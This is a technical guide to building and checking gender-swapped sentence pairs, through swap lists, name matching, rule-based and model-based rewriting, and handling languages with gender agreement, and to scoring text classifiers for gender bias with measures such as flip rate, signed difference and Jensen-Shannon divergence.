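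*Mankind* and *manslaughter* don't mark any particular person's gender, so they stay off the list. *Man* can also be a verb ("man the desk") or an exclamation ("Man, that hurt"). Several other entries on Lu and colleagues' list also have meanings unrelated to gender. Without a grammar check, "groom the dog" would become "bride the dog", and "he sows the seeds" would become "she boars the seeds". A part-of-speech tagger can prevent many of these errors by limiting swaps to nouns, but it would still allow "a masters degree" to become "a mistresses degree", because *masters* is a noun there too.

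The list also needs the markers of age and gender in forum posts, such as "28m", or the copy will contradict itself.

### Clothing, beauty and pregnancy

Draelos includes words that are only culturally associated with gender. On her list, *petticoat* becomes *trousers*, *gown* becomes *coat*, and *beautiful* and *handsome* replace each other. She added *perfume* and *cologne* after finding that the program had missed them. She also edited one scene by hand, moving shaving lather from the man's cheek to the woman's ankle.

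*Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016) takes the opposite approach and treats doubtful cases as neutral. The researchers were removing gender associations from a model's representations of words, and they looked for words whose dictionary definitions contain a term such as *female* or *brother*. They counted *vest* as neutral even though its definition mentions men, because people of every gender wear any given type of clothing. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective.

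The two kinds of list test different things. Suppose a classifier adds *p* to a text's score when its subject is female, *q* when the text contains *gown* instead of *coat*, and a further *r* when both are true. With a strict list, "She wore a gown" becomes "He wore a gown", and the difference in score is

(p + q + r) − q = p + r

With a broad list, it becomes "He wore a coat", and the difference is

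(p + q + r) − 0 = p + q + r

If the classifier rates how professional a text sounds and responds only to *gown*, which lowers the score by 0.10, then *q* is −0.10 and the other terms are 0. The strict list correctly gives a difference of 0, but the broad list gives −0.10, which the tester could mistake for an effect of gender.

The strict list has a different weakness. If the classifier responds only to the unusual combination of a man and a gown, lowering the score by 0.10, then *q* is −0.10 and *r* is 0.10. The strict list gives a difference of 0.10 even though the classifier gives women and men in coats the same score. The strict list is still the better choice for a test of gendered words, preferably with sentences that don't mention such clothing. If the sentences must mention it, the tester can add "She wore a coat" and "He wore a coat" to find *p* separately.

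*Pregnant* has no masculine counterpart, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues say the same of *breastfeed* and *uterus*. Draelos leaves words for pregnancy unchanged and swaps the person's gender, which gives sentences such as "The next April David had his little boy."

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their forum posts, and instead told it to move a pregnancy to a female character. In their example, a male narrator's wife says she is exhausted from her pregnancy, and his sister tells her to stop complaining. In the swapped version, the narrator is a pregnant woman with a husband, and her brother tells her to stop complaining. This version is plausible, but the narrator is now the target of the remark instead of a bystander, so a change in the verdict could come from the new roles. Sharma and colleagues also let the model reject a post if the swap made no sense, which is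 the safer option for pregnancy.

### Names

If a tester changes pronouns but not names, "Anna lost her keys" becomes "Anna lost his keys". Researchers have tried three ways to avoid this mismatch. The table shows how these methods, and a list without names, change "Anna told her brother that she had won", where *she* is Anna. All four are attempts at a full swap.

| Treatment of names | Version the classifier compares | With |
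|---|---|---|
| Ignore names | Anna told her brother that she had won. | Anna told his sister that he had won. |
| Leave words for named people alone | Anna told her brother that she had won. | Anna told her sister that she had won. |
| Replace names with codes | E1 told her brother that she had won. | E1 told his sister that he had won. |
| Exchange paired names | Anna told her brother that she had won. | Adam told his sister that he had won. |

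The second treatment is Lu and colleagues' grammatical intervention, which changes only the brother's gender in this sentence. The resulting pair measures the effect of his gender, so it is neither a full swap nor a swap of Anna alone. If everyone in a sentence has a name, the copy is identical to the original.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out a further problem when the copies are used as training data. A text that calls Tom a powerful executive keeps its *he* in the copy, so the data contains the association twice.

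Zhao and colleagues use a program that finds names and consistently replaces them with codes, so that "Barack Obama" becomes "E1 E2" and a later "Obama" becomes "E2". To build their dictionary of gendered terms, they showed each phrase, with names already coded, to five crowdworkers, who marked it as male, female or neither and rewrote gendered phrases for the other gender. The researchers compared the original and rewritten phrases to extract rules such as *she* to *he*. When workers had changed a word in different ways, the researchers kept the most frequent change, except for *her*, where they used part-of-speech tags.

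Replacing names with codes removes the gender, age and ethnicity that a name suggests, but it also makes the text unlike what a classifier normally receives. Zhao and colleagues retrained their neural coreference system on coded text, and its F1 on ordinary documents fell from 67.7 to 66.4. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank from 26.6 to 21.3 points on one type of WinoBias sentence and grew from 13.5 to 16.1 on the other. They didn't test their rule-based system on the swapped documents because they couldn't retrain it for codes, a difficulty that also applies to anyone testing a finished classifier.

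### Pairing names by frequency and gender

Hall Maudslay and colleagues replaced names with other names. They used first names from US Social Security card applications, which cover births after 1879 and give each person's gender. For the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, they counted how many people of the name's main gender had it and how many of the other gender did. These two counts are the name's coordinates on a graph. Frequent names lie far from the origin, and names that are almost exclusively male or female lie close to one axis.

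A good partner for a male name is a female name at nearly the same point. If (x₁, x₂) are the counts for one name and (y₁, y₂) those for the other, the distance between them is

d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²)

The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing of all the names with the smallest total distance. A name may not get its nearest neighbour if pairing that neighbour with another name makes the total smaller.

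The invented counts below, in thousands of people, show why both criteria matter. The tester wants to pair a male name, which 900,000 men and 10,000 women have, with a female name.

| Candidate | Women | Men | Total | Share who are women | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 15 | 895 | 98.3% | 20.6 |
| B | 500 | 410 | 910 | 54.9% | 565.7 |
| C | 90 | 1 | 91 | 98.9% | 810.0 |

Matching on frequency alone would select B, because its total is also 910. But nearly half the people called B are men, so the new name would be weak evidence that the person is a woman. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of pairing *Taylor* with *John*. A male Taylor would become John, which is also a man's name, while his pronouns would change to *she* and *her*.

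Matching on gender alone would select C, whose share of women equals the original name's share of men, but C is ten times rarer. If *James* were swapped for *Sybil*, the researchers' example, a classifier might respond to the rarity of *Sybil* instead of its gender. The distance accounts for both gender and frequency, and selects A.

Some names, such as *Amber*, *Rose* and *Mark*, are also ordinary words, so the researchers use a program that recognises names in context. Their record doesn't cover nicknames, so the tester has to add those. Draelos replaced Elizabeth Bennet with Theodore partly because *Theo* and *Teddy* could stand in for *Eliza* and *Lizzy*.

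A fixed pairing of names works in a full swap, where "Anna thanked Adam" becomes "Adam thanked Anna". In a subject-only swap, the same sentence would become "Adam thanked Adam", so the tester needs a second male name.

### What else a name signals

A name can suggest a person's age, class and ethnicity, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that psychologists have used names as a proxy for race. Their two counts include none of this information and combine more than a century of births, so a name popular in the 1920s could be paired with one popular in the 1990s. If Doris becomes Liam in a medical record, a triage classifier may respond to the apparent drop in age, so Harold would be a better choice. Testers can restrict matches to names from the same generation and ethnic group, and use several pairs so that no single name determines the result.

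*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, indicates gender in two ways. One experiment uses the 25 most popular male and the 25 most popular female names from US census data, which the researchers expected the model to recognise. The other uses 25 names that are as gender-neutral as possible, each followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The second approach keeps the name the same, so whatever it suggests about age or class also stays the same. But many applicants don't state their pronouns, so the label itself may affect the decision. In running text, a neutral name with ordinary pronouns avoids this problem, as in "Taylor lost her keys" and "Taylor lost his keys".

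Even a well-matched name is only a clue to gender. Veloso and Schütze treat names as factual evidence of gender but acknowledge that this assumption can be wrong. Testers can change only the name to check separately whether a classifier responds to names the same way it responds to pronouns.

### A compact swap list

The entries below cover the most common cases. Each needs its plural and possessive forms. "Yes" means the entry works in both directions when the word refers to a person and isn't part of a fixed phrase.

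| Masculine | Feminine | Safe both ways? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, boy, male | woman, girl, female | Yes | Exclude *man* as a verb or exclamation |
| father, brother, son, uncle, nephew | mother, sister, daughter, aunt, niece | Yes | Exclude religious titles |
| husband, fiancé, widower | wife, fiancée, widow | Yes | Include *fiance* and *fiancee* |
| father-in-law, stepfather and similar | mother-in-law, stepmother and similar | Yes | Include hyphenated spellings |
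| dad | mum, mom | No | Follow the text's spelling |
| Mr | Ms, Mrs, Miss | No | *Mr* becomes *Ms*, and all three become *Mr* |
| Sir (knight) | Dame | Yes | Change the first name too |
| lord, gentleman | lady | No | Choose by context |
| king, prince, duke | queen, princess, duchess | Yes | Leave out real people |
| Count | Countess | Yes | Only as a capitalised title |
| waiter, landlord, policeman | waitress, landlady, policewoman | Yes | Check that the original's pronouns agree |
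| actor, manager, mayor, poet | actress, manageress, mayoress, poetess | No | Change only feminine to masculine |
| fireman | firewoman | No | Use *firefighter* in both versions |
| bachelor, master, governor, milkman | spinster, mistress, matron, milkmaid | No | Reword or leave out |

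## Producing the pairs and checking them

A swap list gives the replacement for each gendered word, but a program or a person still has to apply it to the sentences. Testers use four methods, which fail in different ways. For example, a rule-based program can change only the words on its list, while a language model rewrites the whole sentence and can change any part of it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Usual failures |
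|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a swap list | The sentence, the list and often part-of-speech tags | The same sentence with listed words replaced | Misses unlisted words and names, and swaps words used in another sense |
| Trained rewriting model | The sentence, sometimes with a chosen person and a target gender | A newly generated sentence | Repeats errors from its training examples and alters other words |
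| Prompted language model | The sentence and an instruction | A newly generated sentence | Leaves some gendered words, alters other words, and may vary between runs |
| Human editor | The sentence and written guidelines | An edited sentence | Costs time, and corrects spelling or punctuation along the way |

### Errors made by rules

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) swapped gendered words in web text, using word lists mostly from Zhao and colleagues. They read a random sample of 500 swapped sentences and found errors in 22 (4.4%), most commonly a pronoun that no longer matched a name. In one, the program changed a baseball pitcher's pronoun but not his name, so Onelki Garcia "had another interesting outing as she only allowed 1 hit".

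Gupta and colleagues considered this rate acceptable for their training data, but in a test it can hide the effect under study. If a classifier gives different labels to the two sentences in a quarter of the faulty pairs, those pairs alone add 1.1 percentage points to the share of pairs with different labels. That is more than the 0.7-point gap that Yang and colleagues found between gender swaps and paraphrases of biographies.

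*Matriarchy Classics* avoids mismatched names because a person chooses a new name for every named character before the program runs (more than fifty in *Pride and Prejudice* and more than eighty in *The Great Gatsby*). Draelos then read all of the swapped *Gatsby* and edited about 38 sentences by hand, and the program detected 4 pronoun errors. The paper gives an error rate of 1%, but it divides these 42 sentences by the novel's 4,152 gendered words. Dividing by the novel's 3,407 sentences gives 1.2%.

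For *Pride and Prejudice* the figure is about 15 of 7,104 sentences, or 0.2%. This is probably too low, because Draelos reread only long excerpts of that book. On the other hand, some of her edits to *Gatsby* were not strictly corrections. For example, she changed "a celebrated tenor" to an alto and "a notorious contralto" to a countertenor. A tester using a strict swap list would have left both voice types unchanged.

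Draelos points out that her program cannot change a word that is not on its list, but it can still wrongly change a listed word that has a second meaning. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) shows this with the swap list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, which turned "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The list also lacked *herself* and *himself*, so a sentence about a programmer called Laura became one about Anthony, who discovered his passion "after teaching herself some Python".

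### Trained rewriting models

A model can learn to handle words that no list contains, but it needs sentence pairs to train on. Qian and colleagues trained such a model, the perturber, on their human rewrites. When it works as intended, it changes only the words that refer to one chosen person, so its output is a subject-only swap.

One comparison ran the perturber and two rule-based tools, AugLy and TextFlint, on a sentence in which a woman leans over "to kiss her friends cheek" and then sits down beside her. TextFlint changed nothing. AugLy changed every pronoun to *he* or *him*, which produced "him friends cheek". The perturber wrote "his friends cheek" and kept the last *her* for the friend, but it also capitalized the first letter of the sentence, which was lowercase in the original.

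On a test set of human rewrites, the perturber's output differed from the human version by an average of 5.2 word edits, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint. An edit is not necessarily an error, because two people may choose different names for the same character. The comparison may also put a tool that swaps every pronoun at a disadvantage, since the human rewrites change the references to only one person.

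Tokpo and Calders had no human rewrites, so they repaired rule-made copies and trained on those. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The swap list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues produces a first copy of each text.
2. A language model marks the words that are improbable in their context, such as *Spinster* before "of Accountancy", and a program blanks them out.
3. A second language model fills the blanks.
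4. A classifier that predicts gender from text discards the copies that still look like the original gender.

They then trained a rewriting model both to reproduce the repaired copy and to produce text that a gender classifier assigns to the new gender. On biographies, the finished model changed the gender in 99.0% of cases, as measured by a separate classifier. The figure fell to 50.9% when they trained the model on unrepaired copies and dropped the classifier objective.

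The model corrected *Spinster* and *herself* in most cases where the rules had failed, but it made new mistakes. In one biography, "her Bachelor of Nursing" became "his Master of Nursing", so the man in the copy has a higher degree than the woman in the original. A classifier that screens job applicants could score the two texts differently for that reason alone. In other samples, "I couldn't read an article" became "I didn't even read an article", and a book title changed from *Eat This Again* to *Eat That Again*. Tokpo and Calders inspected samples themselves but did not commission a formal human evaluation, so the frequency of such changes is unknown.

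Their second objective may encourage some of these edits. A gender classifier trained on biographies can use any word more common in one gender's texts, including words about work, so a rewriting model can meet the objective partly by changing those words. For the same reason, a high score from such a classifier does not show that only the gendered words changed.

### Prompted language models

Prompting a general language model requires no training data. In July 2026, Draelos gave ChatGPT the opening of *The Great Gatsby* and told it to swap only the gendered words. It changed the narrator's dog from *him* to *her* but left "a Finnish woman" who cooked the narrator's breakfast as a woman. Draelos attributes this to the model's difficulty with a man cooking breakfast. A single sentence cannot establish that cause, but if a model more often leaves women unchanged in domestic scenes, whatever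 the reason, the surviving pairs will contain too few men in such scenes.

A second model can check the first model's output. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) used one language model to produce versions of prompts and comments for different identity groups, including women and men. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected grammatical errors and flagged versions that no longer made sense or might need a different label. In one example, a request for "a cool LGBTQ+ bar" became one for "a cool straight bar", which may sound exclusionary.

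After people reviewed the flagged cases, the researchers removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts. This 0.3% is not the error rate, because the second model had already repaired other copies and people did not review copies it did not flag.

### Human editors

People can tell whom a pronoun refers to and notice when a sentence no longer makes sense. They are also fairly consistent. Qian and colleagues compared passages that several annotators had rewritten for the same word and target, and found that 95% of the words in their versions agreed. Part of this agreement is automatic, since most words in a passage stay the same in any rewrite.

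Their editors still made some unrequested changes. One passage contained the misspelling "schocking", marked "[sic]" in the source, and the rewritten version has "shocking". The perturber learned to make such corrections too. Because only the copy is corrected, the two texts in each such pair also differ by a typing error. If the tester prefers correct spelling, the original needs the same correction.

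*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) also compared human edits with those of three language models, although for a different task. The task was to reverse the label of a sexist or hateful post with as few changes as possible. On sexist posts, people changed an average of 2.4 words and ChatGPT changed 11.6. On hate speech, the figures were 6.7 and 14.5. For instance, ChatGPT turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into a statement that the speaker had no preference between female and male ones.

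The two other models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, made short edits that often failed to reverse the label. One edit changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks to say that they are less willing, which is still a sexist generalisation. Two of the researchers labelled 600 model edits without seeing the originals and found that 57% of the edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had not reversed the label. ChatGPT failed less often, in 14% of its edits for sexism and 42% of those for hate speech.

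These results probably overstate how much better people are than models at making gender-swapped pairs today. Swapping gendered words is a narrower task than removing sexism, the models date from 2023 or earlier, and earlier researchers had already checked the human edits and removed invalid ones. But the difference in length matters for any minimal pair, because changing twelve words when two or three would be enough doesn't isolate the words under test.

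### When the rest of the text changes to suit the new gender

Random mistakes in the swapped copies mostly add noise to a test. It is more serious if the model writing the copies also changes other content to fit the new gender, because those changes skew the results in one direction and can be mistaken for an effect of the gendered words.

Some such changes come from assumptions about couples. In *ProText*, researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite texts in a journalistic or humorous style. One text described Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", without giving Eli's gender, and GPT-4o changed the phrase to "her husband". In another, a writer looked forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", and Gemini added that Kelsey was making "an honest man" of the writer. These cases and other mishandled details, such as a hunter and a barber's customer who became men, made up 2.2%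 of the data.

The researchers had not asked for a gender swap, and they tested the models in April 2025, so newer ones may do better. But such an assumption would spoil a swap that changes only the subject's gender. In the correct copy of "Mrs Clark told her husband that she had hired his sister", Mr Clark has a husband. A model that associates men with wives may write "Mr Clark told his wife that he had hired her sister", which changes the spouse's gender as well.

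Versions with singular *they* have a similar weakness. When one text in *ProText* introduced a neighbour called Mr Jackson and continued with "They seem fine", Gemini rewrote him as a family, "the Jacksons".

Some researchers want the surrounding content to change too. Sturman and colleagues told their model to adapt the context, so that a Muslim friend who goes to a mosque becomes a Hindu friend who goes to a temple. The result is plausible, but a classifier's response may depend on *mosque* and *temple* as well as on the religious labels. Gendered pairs involve the same choice, between a strict swap list and a broad one that includes clothing.

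Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, show how much other content a language model can associate with gender. They worked with short biographies and edited each one in three steps:

1. A language model converts the biography into a vector, which is a long list of numbers that represents the text.
2. A program shifts the vectors of men's biographies so that their average and spread match those of women's biographies, or the reverse.
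3. Another model converts each shifted vector back into text.

To make a biography female, the program moves the vector towards a typical woman's biography instead of replacing particular words. This can also introduce other details that are more common in women's biographies. One original describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who handles "a variety of different issues". In the female version, the lawyer's practice areas include family law. When the researchers moved the vector further in the same direction, the resulting version described a lawyer who works entirely in family law, including child custody. Across the collection, the title *Dr* often became *Ms* when a male doctor became female, and words such as *developer* and *managers* became more frequent when women became men.

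Converting a vector back into text is imprecise even without a shift, and it can alter numbers or places. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared the shifted biographies with ones converted to vectors and back without a shift, so the conversion alone does not explain the gender-typical words. Testers would rarely make pairs this way, but a model that rewrites text directly may use the same associations.

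Human raters identified 86% of the feminised biographies as being about women, compared with 10% of the originals. A check of gender alone would therefore have accepted most of these copies, including ones in which a general lawyer had become a specialist in child custody.

### Languages in which other words agree with gender

Even a subject-only swap changes more words in Spanish than in English, because Spanish articles, adjectives and many job nouns change with gender, while English adjectives and most job nouns do not. The changed words are in bold.

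| Version | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | La ingeniera alemana dijo que estaba cansada porque su marido estaba enfermo. | The German engineer said that she was tired because her husband was ill. |
| Subject-only swap | **El ingeniero alemán** dijo que estaba **cansado** porque su marido estaba enfermo. | The German engineer said that **he** was tired because **his** husband was ill. |
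| Full swap | **El ingeniero alemán** dijo que estaba **cansado** porque su **esposa** estaba **enferma**. | The German engineer said that **he** was tired because **his wife** was ill. |

The subject-only swap changes four words in Spanish and two in English, and they are different kinds of words. Spanish *su* can mean *his* or *her*, so it stays the same, while the words for *engineer*, *German* and *tired* all change. The swap must not change *enfermo* ("ill"), because it agrees with the husband. The program therefore has to identify which noun each adjective agrees with, as well as which person each noun refers to.

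The extra changes make the result harder to interpret. If a classifier scores the Spanish copies differently, it may be responding to the rarity of *ingeniera*, since feminine job nouns are often much less common than masculine ones. In English, *engineer* is the same in both versions, so it cannot cause a difference.

#### A method for Spanish and Hebrew

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a method that changes one noun and then adjusts the words that agree with it. Their example is "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled"). The method works as follows:

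1. A parser records each word's dictionary form, part of speech, gender and number, and finds which word it depends on. For example, *alemán* depends on *ingeniero*.
2. The program changes the gender of one noun that denotes a person, here *ingeniero*, from masculine to feminine.
3. A statistical model infers which other words must change gender. Here they are *el*, *alemán* and *experto*, but not *es* or *muy*.
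4. Another model produces the new forms from the dictionary forms, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta".

The third step is the main contribution. Let *m* be a complete set of grammatical tags for the sentence, such as "feminine singular" for each word that has gender. The model gives each possible set a probability proportional to

∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The product runs over every link between a word *i* and the word *j* it depends on. The factor ψ measures how well the two words' tags go together, given their parts of speech and the type of link. The model learns ψ from sentences that linguists have analysed. The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals a constant α if the word keeps its original tag and 1 if the tag changes. The researchers set α to about 2.7.

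For *alemán*, once the noun is feminine, the program in effect compares two products:

keep masculine: α · ψ(masculine adjective, feminine noun)

change to feminine: 1 · ψ(feminine adjective, feminine noun)

The adjective changes if the model scores the matching tags more than 2.7 times as highly as the mismatched ones. The model uses only the grammatical structure, not the words themselves, so it treats every adjective in the same position alike.

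Native speakers prepared correct answers for 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. The researchers compared their model with a few hand-written rules. These rules covered articles and adjectives in Spanish, and adjectives and verbs in Hebrew, where verbs also mark gender. Precision is the share of a method's gender changes that were correct, recall is the share of necessary changes that it made, and F1 combines the two. All figures are percentages and exclude the noun that the program changed on purpose.

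| Language and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, hand-written rules | 97.0 | 51.5 | 67.2 | 86.3 |
| Spanish, statistical model | 92.7 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 89.5 |
| Hebrew, hand-written rules | 89.0 | 40.1 | 55.3 | 83.6 |
| Hebrew, statistical model | 87.1 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 86.8 |

The figures in the table are for the simpler of two versions of the model. The other, a neural version, did about equally well. The model's main fault was leaving words unchanged, missing about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. Every word in the copy must be right for a test, and the sentences averaged 37 words, so the share of fully correct sentences must have been lower than the share of correct word forms.

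The model had no information about coreference. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), both nouns describe the same man. When the model changed *ingeniero* to *ingeniera*, it did not always change *escritor* to *escritora*, because two nouns joined by *and* often refer to different people. Zmigrod and colleagues left coreference out because its links would form loops, and their method can calculate exact probabilities only for a structure without loops.

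#### A Ukrainian pipeline

A language model can adjust agreement while it rewrites the sentence, without a separate grammatical model. In *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique* (2025), Nahurna and Romanyshyn used this approach for Ukrainian, in which adjectives and past-tense verbs agree with the noun. In their example, the masculine *cherhovyi likar* ("doctor on duty") and *poinformuvav* ("informed") become the feminine *cherhova likarka* and *poinformuvala*.

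The pairs came from 1,513 sentences with job titles, of which 83% were masculine and 3.8% feminine. The imbalance is partly historical, because official guidance on forming feminine job titles dates from 2019. GPT-4o-mini wrote a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, using a prompt that included a list of the names and job titles in the sentence, worked examples, and three male and three female names to choose from. Sixteen native speakers then reviewed the copies, accepting 58.5%, correcting 37.6% and dismissing 3.9% as too complex or ambiguous.

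The errors included incorrect grammatical agreement, nonexistent feminine job titles, invented names, and changes to unrelated nouns. Some originals were already inconsistent because Ukrainian writers have often used masculine job titles for women. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so stronger models may need fewer corrections.

Automatic measures hardly detected these problems. About 97% of the copies had the same number of words and punctuation marks as the originals, but people had to correct more than a third of the copies. Before the researchers gave the open model Aya-101 any special training, its output matched the corrected copy exactly in only 15% of cases, but its average score on a standard measure of similarity in meaning was 0.97 out of 1. Most words in a gender-swapped copy should stay the same, so even a faulty copy is very similar to the right answer.

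Nahurna and Romanyshyn then trained Aya-101 on the corrected pairs. It produced the right job titles in 82% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. However, they did not give it names to choose from, and a quarter of the female names it generated were *Nataliia*. A classifier's response to that one name would therefore have a disproportionate effect on the test result.

### Checking the pairs

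Draelos argues that comparing each copy with its original is of little help to a proofreader, because the comparison mostly shows intended changes. A program can solve this by hiding the changes that the swap list allows. The following checks apply to pairs made by any method:

1. **List every changed word.** A program lines up the two sentences and records each difference, including capitals, punctuation and spaces.
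2. **Reject changes that are not on the swap list.** Names need their own list. In a language with agreement, the program should also accept a change of form if the dictionary form is the same and only the gender differs.
3. **Look for gendered words that did not change.** After a full swap, any that remain need an explanation, such as a fixed phrase. After a subject-only swap, each one should refer to someone other than the subject.
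4. **Swap the copy back and compare it with the original.** Differences reveal entries that lose information and changes that the method makes inconsistently.
5. **Have people rate a sample.** They should judge whether each sentence is grammatical, what gender each person in it has, and whether the two versions describe the same events.

Each check misses some faults that another finds, as these examples show. The first three are attempts at a subject-only swap of the Mrs Clark sentence.

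| Faulty copy | Fault | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Clark informed his husband that he had hired his sister. | *Told* became *informed* | 2, because neither word is on the list |
| Mr Clark told his husband that she had hired his sister. | *She* should be *he* | 3 |
| Mr Clark told his wife that he had hired her sister. | The husband became a wife | 5, because every changed word is on the list |
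| Mr Lee resigned. (from "Miss Lee resigned.") | The title no longer shows marital status | 4, because *Mr* becomes *Ms* |
| He has a spinster's degree. (from "She has a bachelor's degree.") | *Bachelor* does not mark gender here | 5, because swapping back restores the original |

The third example shows why a general swap list is not enough for subject-only swaps. Before making the copies, the tester can mark the words in each original that refer to the subject. The program can then reject any copy in which other words changed, without relying on a human rater.

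Swapping a sentence back to check the first swap is also unreliable when a language model does both swaps. A model that leaves "a Finnish woman" unchanged both times will pass the check, because the result matches the original. If the result differs from the original, either swap could have caused the error.

The raters should see originals and copies in random order, without knowing which is which. The originals provide a baseline, because raters will find fault with some unedited sentences. Avitan and colleagues had raters judge readability as well as gender. The raters significantly preferred the originals to the copies when the swap changed women to men, but not when it changed men to women. A tester should therefore report the ratings for each direction separately. If only the male copies read badly, a classifier that responds to awkward wording will appear to respond to gender.

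A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the fault rate. If raters find no faults in *n* randomly chosen pairs, the true fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% for 100 pairs and 1% for 300. The 22 faults that Gupta and colleagues found in 500 sentences are consistent with a true rate between about 2.9% and 6.6%.

Having people read every pair is simpler for a test set of a few hundred pairs. The tester can correct a faulty copy or discard the pair, but should record how many pairs each check removed and what they were about. If most of the discarded sentences describe men doing housework, for example, the remaining pairs cannot show how the classifier treats such sentences.

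## Scoring a classifier on the pairs

Once the pairs have passed the checks, the tester runs the classifier on both sentences in each pair and compares the outputs. The tester can summarise these comparisons in several ways, and a classifier can look neutral on one measure and biased on another.

### The measures

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose two members receive different labels. It needs only the labels, so it works even when a classifier gives no scores. However, it misses any change in score that doesn't cross the threshold between labels. If a classifier labels messages "urgent" above 0.5, a change from 0.55 to 0.45 is a flip, but an equally large change from 0.95 to 0.85 is not. The flip rate also doesn't show which gender the flips favour, so 60 flips count the same whether they all favour women or are evenly divided.

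The signed difference is the score of the female version minus the score of the male version. Its mean shows which version scores higher on average and includes changes that don't cross the threshold, but positive and negative differences cancel out. The mean absolute difference, which Lu and colleagues use to summarise their results for occupations, avoids this by ignoring the signs, but it doesn't show which version scores higher.

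Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to all the labels, which is useful when there are more than two. Let P(k) and Q(k) be the probabilities of label *k* for the two versions, and let M(k) be their average. The divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

where each sum runs over all the labels. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. With two labels, the change from 0.55 to 0.45 gives 0.007 and the change from 0.95 to 0.85 gives 0.021. The divergence is larger near certainty because the probability of the unlikely label has tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15. Like the absolute difference, it has no direction.

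| Measure | What it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of pairs with different labels | Direction, and changes that don't cross the threshold |
| Mean signed difference | Average of female minus male | Differences in opposite directions, which cancel |
| Mean absolute difference | Average size of the difference | Direction |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Distance between the two sets of label probabilities | Direction |
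| Regression coefficient | Average effect of swapping towards female, allowing for an effect of editing | Differences in opposite directions, which cancel |

### Female minus male

Programs often store the results as "original" and "copy". Subtracting the original's score from the copy's works if every original is about a man, as when Lu and colleagues start from sentences with *he*. In a mixed collection, the same effect of gender has opposite signs depending on whether the copy is female or male, as the four invented pairs below show.

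| Original | Female version | Male version | Copy minus original | Female minus male | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.54 | 0.46 | +0.08 | +0.08 | Yes |
| Female | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.08 | +0.08 | No |
| Male | 0.34 | 0.30 | +0.04 | +0.04 | No |
| Female | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 | −0.04 | No |
| **Mean** | | | **+0.02** | **+0.04** | **25%** |

Averaging the copy's score minus the original's score can hide a gender effect. If a classifier scored every sentence 0.05 higher when it was about a woman, and half the originals were about women, the positive and negative differences would cancel and the average would be 0.

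When a text mentions two people, the "female version" is the one with a female subject. The signed difference for a full swap of a mixed couple is then *b* − *c* in the formula for two people.

Recoding the sign doesn't remove every effect of editing. Copies may read slightly worse than originals, and if most originals are about men, most of the awkward sentences will be about women. A regression can separate the two effects:

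copy − original = k + β·t

Here *t* is +1 if the copy is female and −1 if it is male, β is the effect of gender, and *k* is the effect of being an edited copy. Suppose female copies score 0.03 higher than their originals on average, and male copies score 0.07 lower than theirs. Then β is 0.05 and *k* is −0.02. If 80% of the originals were about men, the plain average of the female score minus the male score would be 0.038, which is too low. The regression gives 0.05 whatever the proportion of originals about men, if editing has the same effect in both directions.

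### Differences that cancel

Suppose a classifier scores complaints about deliveries 0.05 higher when a woman writes them and complaints about car repairs 0.05 lower. With equal numbers of each, the mean signed difference and β are both 0, although the classifier uses gender every time. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested BERT-large on coreference. Its accuracy differed by only 0.5 percentage points between male and female passages, but 12.6% of its answers switched between right and wrong when the genders changed, compared with 10.3% when only the names moved.

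The mean absolute difference would be 0.05 for the complaints classifier, but it is also above 0 for a classifier that responds at random to small edits. If these random differences have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, their mean absolute value is about 0.04. The flip rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence have the same problem, because random changes can only increase them.

Testers should therefore report both a signed and an unsigned measure. They can also report the signed difference for each kind of sentence, as long as they choose the kinds before looking at the results. Otherwise they could pick whichever kinds show a large difference.

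### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

A tester runs a triage classifier on 1,000 pairs and counts the labels.

| | Male version urgent | Male version not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Female version urgent** | 300 | 40 |
| **Female version not urgent** | 20 | 640 |

The label flips in 60 pairs, so the flip rate is 6%. The classifier labels 340 female versions and 320 male versions urgent, so the net shift is 2 percentage points towards "urgent" for women.

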